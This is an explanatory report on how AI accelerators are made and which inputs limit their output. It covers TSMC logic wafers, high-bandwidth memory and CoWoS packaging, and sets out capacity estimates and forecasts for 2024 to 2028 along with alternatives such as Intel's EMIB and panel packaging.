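# Non-Nvidia AI accelerators, interconnects and advanced packaging as limits on frontier AI

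## What goes into an AI accelerator, and who makes each part?

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices). The best-known accelerators are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia. Rival designs include Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Amazon's Trainium, AMD's Instinct series and, in China, Huawei's Ascend. A developer of the most capable ("frontier") models needs tens or hundreds of thousands of such chips. Leaders at most major AI companies have said publicly that they want more than they can get, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. Nvidia and most of its rivals buy parts from the same few firms, which limits how much the rival designs can ease the shortage.

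Developers use accelerators for training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, by running huge amounts of data through the model and adjusting the parameters a little at each step. Inference runs the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Both consist mainly of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and a chip's peak speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is the headline number on its specification sheet. Performance also depends on memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can move each second between its memory and its arithmetic units. Arithmetic speed usually limits training, while memory bandwidth often limits inference.

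### From design to data centre

An accelerator starts as a set of design files that describe the chip's physical layout. Producing these files for a cutting-edge chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and companies such as Nvidia and AMD have tens of thousands of employees. Google designs the overall architecture of its TPU, while the American chip company Broadcom does the physical design, places the manufacturing orders and sells the finished chips to Google. Amazon relies on Annapurna Labs, a chip designer it bought, with help from the outside firms Marvell and Alchip. Broadcom has also begun shipping OpenAI's first chip, the trade publication CRN reported in *Broadcom Q3 Results* in September 2026.

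None of these American designers makes its own silicon. They send their designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which prints the circuits onto wafers, thin silicon discs 300 millimetres across. Each wafer yields dozens of usable logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's most advanced logic capacity (range 85% to 95%). The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands builds.

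Nvidia and its competitors also share production processes. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations, Google's sixth TPU and Amazon's Trainium2 use TSMC's 5-nanometre family of processes. AMD's MI350 and Google's seventh TPU (TPU v7) use TSMC's newer 3-nanometre family, N3, and Nvidia's Rubin generation moves to N3 as well.

The most expensive component of an accelerator is its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked vertically. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most HBM. They ship the stacks to TSMC, which joins them to the logic dies in one package using a process it calls chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS). The stacks and logic dies sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of very dense wiring, so data has only a short way to travel.

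After a final test, the package goes onto a circuit board with its power supply, and the board goes into a server. Nvidia sells some complete servers itself; Dell, Supermicro and the large cloud companies assemble many of the others. Blackwell chips mostly reach customers in the NVL72, a rack that holds 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors (CPUs). Cables and switches then connect the chips into a cluster. Networking has brought in 15% to 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in recent years, according to Epoch AI's reading of the company's accounts.

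Huawei is the exception to nearly all of this. US export controls restrict its access to TSMC, so it builds Ascend chips through a separate manufacturing chain. Until recently, it relied on the same suppliers as everyone else. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) notes that Huawei imported HBM and TSMC-made logic dies until the controls tightened.

### Adding up chips of different kinds

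A count of chips says little when one chip does several times the work of another. Epoch AI therefore converts everything to H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The formula, from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, is

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit rate of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit rate of an H100).

"8-bit" refers to the precision of the numbers a chip computes with. Chips process shorter numbers faster, and 8 bits is now a common choice for both training and inference. A TPU v7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak 8-bit rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). About one and a half Trainium2 chips equal one H100e.

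These are theoretical peak rates, and two chips with the same peak can differ in memory, bandwidth and software quality. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, and it can be far less accurate for inference. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported in a summary on its *AI chips* page that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks on their own) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit compute. The H100e total would therefore understate growth in agentic inference capacity by more than half.

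Companies often measure computing capacity by the electricity it draws. "A gigawatt of compute" means enough accelerators, with their servers, networks and cooling, to draw a billion watts together. A current chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and a data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips, so a gigawatt supports roughly half a million chips. CRN reported that Broadcom plans, with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, to enable more than 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and its rival Anthropic by the end of 2028.

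Gigawatts are an imperfect measure of computing capacity because the capacity each gigawatt supports changes with each generation of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI at 0.2 gigawatts and 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, and at 1.9 gigawatts and about 1.7 million H100e two years later. Capacity per gigawatt therefore rose from about 0.5 million H100e to 0.9 million. OpenAI disclosed the power figures, and Epoch AI estimated the computing capacity from them using the mix of chips that Nvidia sold in each period.

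By the end of 2025, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators. Nvidia accounted for about half of the units and over 66% of the computing capacity in use, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), so its average chip was about twice as powerful on paper as the average rival's. Google came second. Voronoi's data graphic *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives a finer breakdown, in H100e, of shipments in the last three months of 2025. The shares below come from those numbers and describe new chips, not the installed stock.

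| Designer | Accelerators | Design partners | Shipped, Q4 2025 (H100e) | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Hopper and Blackwell GPUs | none listed | 2,960,000 | 66% |
| Google | TPU | Broadcom | 976,000 | 22% |
| AMD | Instinct | none listed | 226,000 | 5% |
| Amazon | Trainium | Marvell, Alchip | 221,000 | 5% |
| Huawei | Ascend | none listed | 132,000 | 3% |

Google's shipments have grown fast since. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom delivered TPUs worth 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the quarter before. Google may not have gained much on Nvidia, though, because Epoch also finds that the total computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months. If that trend held, the total reached about 9 million H100e in the same quarter, and Google's share of new capacity was still around 22%.

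All of these shares are estimates, and some are much more reliable than others. Nvidia publishes enough for its estimate to be checked. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China up to October 2025, while Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Estimates for Amazon have been far less reliable. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Trainium2 volumes from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed more. Nvidia would still lead after an error of that size, but the order of the smaller designers might change.

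### The input that runs out first

A finished accelerator needs every one of its parts, so the scarcest part sets the number of chips. In symbols:

output = the minimum, over all inputs, of (supply of the input ÷ amount needed per chip).

The input with the lowest ratio is the binding constraint. More of anything else adds nothing to output.

A hypothetical accelerator needs two logic dies, eight stacks of HBM and one-sixteenth of a packaging wafer. In one month, factories can supply 400,000 logic dies, 960,000 stacks and 10,000 packaging wafers. That is enough logic for 200,000 accelerators, enough packaging for 160,000 and enough memory for 120,000, so memory limits the month's output to 120,000. The table shows how output changes when the packaging supply doubles, when the memory supply rises by half, and when both happen.

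| Case | Logic allows | Memory allows | Packaging allows | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 200,000 | 120,000 | 160,000 | 120,000 |
| Packaging doubles | 200,000 | 120,000 | 320,000 | 120,000 |
| Memory rises by half | 200,000 | 180,000 | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| Both | 200,000 | 180,000 | 320,000 | 180,000 |

Doubling the packaging lines adds 20,000 chips a month if there is also more memory, but none otherwise. Expanding memory alone makes packaging the limit, so a second large expansion of memory would be wasted.

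In real supply chains, the amount of each component needed per working chip depends on assembly losses and on the chip's design. When a package fails in assembly, the logic and memory already on it can be lost too. If one package in ten fails this way, a chip designed with eight memory stacks uses almost nine for each working unit. Designs also differ in how much memory they need. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM and the older H200 carries 141, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) points out, so the memory for a million H200s is enough for only about 490,000 B300s. Making fewer chips need not mean less computing power, because the newer chip does more. For example, the number of TPUs shipped rose by about 65% in the third quarter of 2026, while their combined computing power, measured in H100e, doubled.

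Supply can also increase, much more easily for some inputs than for others. In 2025 the four big American designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies, according to one Epoch AI estimate. Makers of phones and PCs used much of the remaining logic dies, so an accelerator designer that runs short of logic can outbid them for wafers. A designer short of HBM has almost no one outside the AI business to outbid, so it has to wait for new factories or take the memory from another accelerator.

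The same applies to a new rival to Nvidia. If its chip needs an input that already limits production, each unit it sells uses parts that could have gone into another company's accelerator. World output of computing power grows only if the newcomer adds to the supply of that input or gets more computing out of it. The rule also applies after manufacturing, because a finished chip can't be used without both electricity and a network.

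### How long a chip is in the making

The parts are also needed at different times. Epoch AI estimates that logic dies are fabricated roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packaged with CoWoS roughly 8 weeks before. The HBM must be available when packaging begins, so it is also needed at least 8 weeks before shipment. An accelerator that ships at the start of January therefore contains logic dies fabricated around mid-September and went into packaging in early November.

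Epoch AI uses shorter lags for logic in other documents, with 10 weeks in the methodology for its components data and 12 in the accompanying FAQ. Part of the difference is that the 10-week figure starts from the finished wafer, so it excludes time in the fabrication plant. That figure is consistent with the remaining steps, which take one to four weeks for testing the wafer and cutting it into dies, then about eight for packaging, assembly and final tests.

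Timing differences of a few weeks matter when working out which input was short. The accelerators that shipped in 2025 used logic from roughly September 2024 to August 2025, so in a market that doubles in nine months, comparing one calendar year's chips with the same year's wafers would be misleading. Inventories complicate the comparison further. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, from raw materials to finished products, and Reuters reported that around 700,000 H200s were in stock at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers once exports were approved.

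A packaging line that opens in January does not increase chip shipments until March at the earliest. Buyers then have to install the chips and bring them online before they can use them for training.

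## Why is advanced packaging hard to expand, and how far has it limited output?

From late 2024 to early 2025, TSMC's CoWoS packaging lines limited global accelerator output more than any other input did. TSMC has increased their capacity several-fold since 2023, but its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in July 2026 that packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

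### How CoWoS joins logic and memory

The wafer in "chip-on-wafer-on-substrate" is not the one that the logic dies came from. In the original version of the process, TSMC makes a separate silicon wafer that carries wiring and no transistors, and later cuts it into interposers. Assembly runs in this order:

1. TSMC prints layers of fine copper wiring on the interposer wafer and fills deep vertical holes in it with copper. These vertical connections, called through-silicon vias, will carry power and signals down through the interposer.
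2. Machines place the logic dies and HBM stacks face down on the wafer. Solder bumps a few hundredths of a millimetre across join them to the wiring.
3. Resin fills the gaps and holds the dies in place. TSMC grinds the wafer from the back until the copper in the holes shows, then adds larger solder bumps there.
4. A saw cuts the wafer into pieces, each an interposer with its own dies on top.
5. Each piece goes onto a substrate, a small board of resin and copper that spreads the connections far enough apart for an ordinary circuit board.

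Ordinary packaging has no interposer. The dies are soldered straight to the substrate, whose wiring is too coarse for HBM. One HBM3E stack has 1,024 data lines leaving along an edge about 10 millimetres long, so the package needs roughly 100 wires per millimetre. Substrate wires and the gaps between them are typically about 10 micrometres wide, which allows 50 wires per millimetre on each layer. Extra layers increase the total less than proportionally, because every wire also needs a vertical connection to its layer, and in a substrate those connections are much wider than the wires. On silicon, wires and gaps of one micrometre allow 500 wires per millimetre. Nvidia's Blackwell has eight stacks around its two logic dies, so its package carries more than 8,000 data lines for memory alone.

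TSMC sells three versions of CoWoS. CoWoS-S uses a full silicon interposer. It offers the finest wiring, but a large sheet of thinned silicon is fragile, and TSMC has to print it in several exposures that line up exactly at the seams. CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with a layer of polymer and copper, which is cheaper and more flexible but has coarser wiring. CoWoS-L uses a similar layer but embeds small silicon bridges in it to provide dense wiring under the places where two dies meet, so no single piece of silicon has to span the package. Nvidia used CoWoS-S for Hopper and moved to CoWoS-L for Blackwell.

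### What slows the expansion

A package works only if every join in it works. TSMC seems to manage this at current sizes, since its CoWoS yields had passed 98% by May 2026, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026), a report in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES. High yields are harder to achieve in bigger packages because they have more joins. If a package with ten dies has a 98% yield, one with twenty dies and equally reliable joins has a yield of 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%.

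Larger packages also bend more. Silicon expands by about 3 parts per million for each degree of warming, and a typical substrate by about 15. Solder sets at around 220°C. When a package 50 millimetres wide then cools by 200 degrees, the substrate would shrink by 0.12 millimetres more than the silicon if the two were free to move. The solder holds them together, so the package warps instead. The bumps underneath are only around a tenth of a millimetre tall, and a bow of that height can leave some of them without contact or crack them later. For a given curvature, the bow grows with the square of the width, so a package 30% wider bows about 70% more.

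Each generation of chips needs more test equipment. Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as Hopper did, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, an October 2026 article based on supply-chain reports. To ship the same number of packages a week, a factory therefore needs three to four times as many testers for Blackwell as for Hopper. Wei confirmed the shortage of testers in July and said TSMC was moving capital spending towards them.

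Equipment is slow to arrive. Tom's Hardware reported that deliveries took up to eight months, compared with three to six before, and that TSMC had stopped haggling over this year's orders to get its tools on time. By July, TSMC's expected equipment needs had reached 1.9 times its original estimate, according to Cliff Hou, a senior executive. Wendell Huang, the chief financial officer, also acknowledged in October that equipment was in tight supply, according to 张's Chinese transcript in *台积电法说会*. Once the existing buildings are full, new tools also need new clean rooms, and Wei says a chip factory takes two to three years to build.

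Every package also needs a substrate larger than its interposer, and TSMC's customers get these substrates from other companies. Larger substrates bend more, and a single defect ruins a bigger and more expensive board. An analyst on the October call listed ABF, the insulating film between a substrate's wiring layers, among the inputs that could delay AI chips. Substrate supply is the least well-documented of the limits because it is unclear how many packages it would allow.

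Part of the shortage is deliberate, because TSMC has little reason to build packaging lines for logic dies that it can't make. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that TSMC plans CoWoS around its supply of N3 wafers. TSMC also does not fully rely on customers' forecasts. Wei told analysts that he believed each forecast but not their total, so TSMC checks progress at the data centres where the chips are meant to go. Packaging, testing, mask-making and some smaller items together get 10% to 20% of TSMC's capital spending, or roughly $6 billion to $13 billion of the 2026 budget.

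### Why wafer counts overstate growth in chips

Analysts report CoWoS capacity in wafers per month, but fewer packages fit on a wafer as packages grow. The standard unit for package size is the reticle limit, the largest area that a lithography tool can expose at once, which is 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. Blackwell's interposer is roughly 3.3 times the limit, or 2,831 square millimetres. It holds two logic dies, each close to the limit in size, and eight memory stacks that together take up about the same area as one such die, with gaps between them. An interposer of 5.5 times the limit covers 4,719 square millimetres.

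Dividing the area of a 300-millimetre wafer, 70,686 square millimetres, by the interposer's area gives 25 packages at the smaller size and 15 at the larger. Neither is achievable, because rectangles don't fill a circle. Suppose the interposers are square, the outer 3 millimetres of the wafer are unusable, and the saw cuts straight across the whole wafer.

At 3.3 times the limit, each square is 53.2 millimetres wide, and 16 fit in rows of three, five, five and three. At 5.5 times the limit, each square is 68.7 millimetres wide, and nine fit. The three-by-three block has a diagonal of 291 millimetres, just within the wafer's usable diameter of 294, and there is no room for a tenth square. The other rows of the table were calculated the same way. The last column is for a square panel 310 millimetres wide, a possible replacement for the round wafer.

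| Interposer size (× reticle limit) | Width of square | Packages per wafer | Total reticle areas per wafer | Packages per 310 mm panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 53 mm | 16 | 53 | 25 |
| 5.5 | 69 mm | 9 | 50 | 16 |
| 9 | 88 mm | 5 | 45 | 9 |
| 14 | 110 mm | 2 | 28 | 4 |

A staggered layout could fit one more package at some of these sizes, but it would need a different way of cutting. Real interposers are also not exactly square, so the counts are approximate.

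If a company doubles the number of wafers it processes while moving every product from 3.3 to 5.5 times the reticle limit, packages per wafer fall from 16 to 9, so it makes only 12.5% more accelerators (2 × 9 ÷ 16 = 1.125). It would need 78% more wafers just to keep the number of accelerators constant.

Computing power falls much less, because the larger package holds more logic and memory. The fourth column shows that a wafer carries 53 reticle areas' worth of interposer at the smaller size and 50 at the larger, a loss of only 6%. Wafer counts are therefore a fair guide to total computing power up to about nine times the reticle limit, though a poor guide to the number of chips. At fourteen times the limit, a wafer loses almost half its useful area. Wei said in October 2026 that TSMC was already making packages of five times the limit and planned to go to nine and then fourteen, according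 to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*. He called the yield at the current size "excellent".

### From the 2023 shortage to the end of 2025

In September 2023, TSMC's then chairman, Mark Liu, said the industry was short of CoWoS capacity, not AI chips, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC* reported. Demand for CoWoS had unexpectedly tripled in a year, and TSMC could meet about 80% of it. Liu expected the shortage to ease around March 2025, and TSMC planned to double its CoWoS capacity by the end of 2024.

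TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI uses year-end estimates from the trade site SemiWiki and the research firm TrendForce. These put capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers per month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Based on the midpoints, capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025.

For most of that time, new lines were fully used as soon as they opened. Epoch AI identifies packaging as the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025, when Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. The shortage eased during 2025, and memory became the tighter constraint. Liu's date was about right, although by then demand had grown far beyond what he was planning for.

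Epoch AI puts those four companies' share of the world's CoWoS capacity at over 90% in 2025 in one analysis and at roughly 80% to 85% in another. It doesn't reconcile the two figures, but most of the difference probably comes from timing. The higher figure covers all of 2025, including the months when the four took almost all the capacity, while the lower one is for the period after the expansion. If their share fell in equal steps from 98% in the first quarter to 82.5% in the fourth, the average for the year, weighted by the rising capacity, would be about 89%.

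Inventory may account for the rest. Epoch AI's whole-year figure includes the packaging used in finished and partly finished chips that Nvidia and AMD had not yet sold. It doesn't include this inventory for Google and Amazon, so Epoch AI considers its estimate of their share slightly too low.

The capacity estimate is also uncertain enough to obscure the difference. Epoch AI puts the supply that went into 2025's chips at 580,000 to 625,000 wafers. If the four companies used 540,000, their share was 93% at the low end and 86% at the high end. Both published figures support the conclusion that almost no one else was using CoWoS in quantity, but neither is enough by itself to establish whether packaging or memory limited output in a given month.

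### Did packaging ease in 2026?

In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues described CoWoS as "tight but easing" and considered chip wafer supply the bigger problem. In June, institutional investors expected the gap between CoWoS supply and demand to shrink from about 20% to 10% by the end of the year, according to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026), which took the figures from Taiwan's Economic Daily News. TrendForce itself expected the severe shortage to begin easing by 2027.

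TSMC's account in July was gloomier. Asked about competition from Intel, Wei said he welcomed it because his packaging lines couldn't keep up, and he described the shortfall as still large. CoWoS was still in short supply in September, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). In October, Taiwan's China Times reported that TSMC was preparing to raise CoWoS prices by 10% to 20%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?*. TSMC has not confirmed the increase. On 15 October, Huang said only that demand remained strong and that the company would ensure enough capacity, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*.

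These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because even the optimistic June forecast left a tenth of demand unmet at the end of the year. The optimists and TSMC disagree about whether the shortage was shrinking or growing. Wei's statement deserves the most weight, because TSMC sees the orders and because he was admitting that customers had a reason to go elsewhere. But as with the inflated forecasts he commented on, the measured gap is too wide if customers ask for more than they can use. A price rise would be better evidence of a shortage than any forecast, because customers would have to pay more for the capacity they claim to need. However, a supplier with such a large market share can also raise prices when supply is adequate.

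The reported gap of 20% is the same as the one Liu described in 2023, although capacity had grown at least sevenfold in between. TSMC has therefore roughly kept pace with the growth in demand. The 2026 shortage also has wider causes than the one in 2023, because server CPUs and custom chips now compete with GPUs for the same lines.

### How much capacity is on the way?

Estimates for the next two years vary widely, and nearly all come from unnamed sources in the Taiwanese supply chain. The Italian outlet TecnoAndroid, which also cites Taiwanese press reports, gives the longest forecast. All figures in the table are for TSMC alone, in wafers per month.

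| Reported by | Original source | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, June 2026 | Economic Daily News | 120,000–140,000 | – | – |
| Tom's Hardware, October 2026 | industry estimates via TrendForce | over 106,000 | 227,000 | – |
| Asianet Newsable, October 2026 | China Times | over 130,000 | over 200,000 | – |
| TecnoAndroid | Taiwanese press | 130,000 (year-end) | – | 260,000 (year-end) |

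Capacity grows 114% in 2027 according to the figures in Tom's Hardware and about 54% according to China Times. Much of the difference comes from the lower 2026 figure in Tom's Hardware, 106,000 wafers per month, which may be an average for the year, while the others are year-end rates. If capacity rose steadily from 70,000 at the end of 2025 to 140,000 at the end of 2026, it would average 105,000 over the year. The 227,000 for 2027 looks like a year-end target, because an average that high would imply a year-end rate well above the 260,000 that TecnoAndroid gives for a year later. If so, comparing 106,000 with 227,000 overstates the growth.

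TSMC has published a growth rate for CoWoS capacity but no wafer counts. At its technology symposium in May, it forecast that capacity would grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, TrendForce reports. Growth of 80% a year would multiply capacity by about 19 over that period. If capacity reaches 200,000 to 227,000 wafers per month in 2027, it would have been 11,000 to 12,000 in 2022, which fits well with Epoch AI's figure of 13,000 to 16,000 for the end of 2023. TSMC's forecast is therefore consistent with the October estimates for 2027.

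Larger packages will use up much of the increase in wafer capacity. If capacity doubles from 130,000 wafers per month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 two years later, and all production moves from 3.3 to 5.5 times the reticle limit over the same period, the number of packages rises only from 2.08 million to 2.34 million a month. Their total interposer area, a closer proxy for computing power, rises by almost 90%. These figures exclude any losses from lower yields or longer tests.

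### Alternatives to TSMC's lines

Intel's EMIB-T embeds small silicon bridges directly in the organic substrate instead of using an interposer. The bridges have vertical connections running through them, and the logic dies and HBM sit on top. Each bridge needs little silicon, and substrates are cut from rectangular panels, so large packages waste less area than they do on a round wafer. However, the substrate becomes harder to make, because it has to hold the bridges precisely in place while staying flat.

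Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in July 2026 that the company's orders were growing and that the process was meeting its targets for yield and reliability. Intel is preparing for customers to increase production in 2027. Chiam and colleagues report that Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPU are adopting EMIB to different degrees. Taiwanese analysts cited by TecnoAndroid put EMIB's capacity at the equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers per month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. That would be 7% to 10% of TSMC's expected capacity in 2027 and about 16% in 2028.

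Even that small share could matter. If TSMC can package 200,000 wafers a month and demand is 10% higher than supply, the gap is 20,000 wafers a month, about as much as Intel could add in 2027. But Intel would have to meet its schedule at sizes and volumes it has yet to prove. Wei hinted in October that TSMC would help customers whose chips were held up because Intel couldn't deliver, Asianet Newsable reported. TSMC has a commercial reason not to worry much about the competition, because every chip Intel packages may still need TSMC's logic dies.

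**Outside packagers.** Specialist assembly companies have more capacity to offer in the short run. TSMC or its customers can send work to ASE and its subsidiary SPIL in Taiwan, or to the American company Amkor, which run processes similar to CoWoS. Nvidia, for example, turned to Amkor to package H200s for China. According to the June estimate in TrendForce, these companies would add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers per month in 2026, bringing the industry total close to 200,000. That total may be too high. If an outside company only mounts finished interposers on substrates for TSMC, counting both companies' wafers counts the same packages twice.

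**AMD's bridge packaging.** AMD connected logic and HBM in its 2021 MI200 accelerators with its own bridge design, the elevated fan-out bridge. The bridge sits in a moulded layer above the substrate, so the substrate can be standard. AMD went back to a TSMC silicon interposer for the MI300. A large accelerator can therefore work without CoWoS, but there is no good public estimate of how much capacity this design could add now.

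TSMC plans to replace the round wafer with rectangular panels, in a process called CoPoS (chip-on-panel-on-substrate). In the calculation above, a 310-millimetre panel has 36% more area than a wafer but holds 56% more packages at 3.3 times the reticle limit and twice as many at fourteen times. The advantage is greatest for packages that TSMC doesn't yet make. Wei said in April that TSMC was building a pilot line and expected production "a couple of years later" (transcript of *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). TrendForce expects pilot production in mid-2027 and full production in 2028 or 2029, with Nvidia's Feynman generation as the first product, so panels won't ease the current shortage.

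**GlobalFoundries' interposers.** The American chipmaker GlobalFoundries agreed in October 2026 to make silicon interposers for TSMC in the United States. The contract is worth $2 billion over five years, and production should ramp up in the first half of 2028, according to Tom's Hardware. The agreement adds capacity only for the first step of CoWoS. TSMC or another packager still has to attach the dies, mount the interposers on substrates and test the result, so the output of finished packages won't rise if those later steps are already at full capacity.

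TSMC makes advanced logic wafers in Arizona but has no packaging there yet, so it flies them to Taiwan to be packaged. In July it announced a further $100 billion of investment in the state, for both chip factories and advanced packaging plants. Wei expected this to add at least four plants, counting both kinds, but declined to give a firm schedule. TSMC is also building 13 plants in Taiwan for leading-edge chips and advanced packaging over the next several years.

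## Do memory and logic wafers now limit output more than packaging?

Since about mid-2025, HBM has probably limited accelerator output more than packaging has, and N3 wafers became a second limit in 2026.

### Why HBM is scarce

HBM stacks consist of DRAM, the same kind of working memory that phones, PCs and servers use. Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM. It needs more because HBM dies lose area to vertical connections and a very wide interface, and because one faulty die can spoil a whole stack. The ratio is rising to nearly four with HBM4, which started shipping in volume in 2026, and will be higher still with its successor, HBM4E. Chiam and colleagues' demand figures for 2026 imply that HBM makes up about 9% of DRAM bits but takes 22% to 28% of the wafers.

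Newer accelerators also carry more HBM. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra and Rubin have 50% more than the first Blackwell, and Rubin Ultra is due to have about four times as much as Rubin. AMD's MI400 has 50% more than the MI350. Amazon's Trainium3 and one version of Google's eighth-generation TPU use stacks of twelve dies, up from eight in their predecessors. Nvidia also wants HBM4 to run at about 11 gigabits per second on each data line, and memory makers struggle to reach that speed with good yields.

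Ordinary DRAM would use fewer wafers than HBM, but it is far too slow. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a podcast interview from March 2026, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel compares how much data each type can deliver along the same length of chip edge. An HBM4 stack takes up 11 to 13 millimetres of edge and has 2,048 data lines, each making about 10 billion transfers a second, for a total of roughly 2.5 terabytes per second. Ordinary DDR5 memory fits 64 to 128 lines into the same space and delivers 64 to 128 gigabytes per second, or 20 to 40 times less. An accelerator with DDR5 would have plenty of memory, but its arithmetic units would be idle most of the time for lack of data.

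Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories, and they started again only after prices had risen. A memory factory takes about two years to build, so Patel expected no significant new space before late 2027 or 2028. Memory makers also now have less reason to switch wafers in their existing factories to HBM. Ordinary DRAM has become so expensive that its profit margins are close to or above those on HBM under existing contracts, according to Chiam and colleagues.

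Expensive memory reduces sales of phones and PCs, which frees some DRAM. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free 7% of all DRAM bits, equal to nearly 80% of 2026's HBM demand. But a wafer yields a quarter to a third as many bits of HBM as of ordinary DRAM, so even if memory makers switched every freed wafer to HBM, the added supply would equal only 20% to 27% of that demand. With the 10% to 15% fall that Chiam and colleagues expect, it would equal 8% to 16%.

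### How much of the HBM supply do AI chips use?

Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used between 64% and 68% of the world's HBM throughout 2024, measured by value, according to Epoch AI. Their share rose to about 85% in the first quarter of 2025, 92% in the third and 97% in the fourth. Their share of CoWoS capacity fell over the same period, from 99% in the first quarter to 84% in the fourth.

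China explains much of the first jump in the HBM share. Chinese companies stockpiled HBM before US export controls took effect in December 2024, and Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks that month. Then they largely dropped out of the market. Epoch AI's figures imply that the four American designers used about $4.9 billion of HBM in the last quarter of 2024 and $5.6 billion in the next, only 15% more. The later rise is better evidence of a shortage, because by the fourth quarter of 2025 the four were using almost $11 billion of HBM a quarter and there was hardly any left for them to take from other buyers.

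To estimate supply, Epoch AI divides a memory maker's quarterly HBM revenue by its estimated share of the market. It then checks the totals against Micron's figures for the whole market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. To estimate demand, it multiplies the number of chips by the memory in each and by a price per gigabyte, then adds packaging losses and inventory. It repeats the calculation 10,000 times with different assumptions to get a 90% range. In about 5% of those runs, the four designers used more HBM in 2025 than the world produced. Other buyers therefore probably did get some of the supply, but their share could be much smaller than the tenth in Epoch AI's central estimate.

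The annual shares, about 66% in 2024 and 90% in 2025, are more reliable than the quarterly ones. The fourth-quarter figure of 97% depends on when Nvidia bought the memory it held in stock. Epoch AI assigns 70% of the unused HBM and all the unfinished chips to that quarter, although Nvidia's accounts run to late January, so the true share may be a few points lower. HBM would still be in tighter supply than CoWoS. TrendForce's separate estimates for the same four companies add up to 95% for all of 2025.

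HBM also makes up a growing share of the cost of making an accelerator. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from 52% of the four designers' component spending in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%. The increase is clear if only the cost of memory is uncertain, with ranges of 48% to 56% for early 2024 and 60% to 67% for late 2025. If every other cost is also wrong, in the opposite direction from memory, the ranges overlap, at 42% to 62% and 54% to 73%.

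HBM's rising share of cost doesn't prove that memory is scarce. The H100 carries 80 gigabytes of HBM and the B300 carries 288, so the share could have risen even if every chip designer had been able to buy as much as it wanted. Stronger evidence of scarcity is that almost no one other than these designers was still buying HBM.

### How N3 became crowded

In 2025, phones and PCs took most of TSMC's N3 output, and Apple alone probably used more than the four accelerator designers combined. Google's TPU v7 and AMD's MI350 were already on N3, and Nvidia's Rubin and Amazon's Trainium3 are joining them in 2026. Supporting chips are also moving to N3, including the Vera CPU in Nvidia's Rubin racks and the switches that connect the GPUs.

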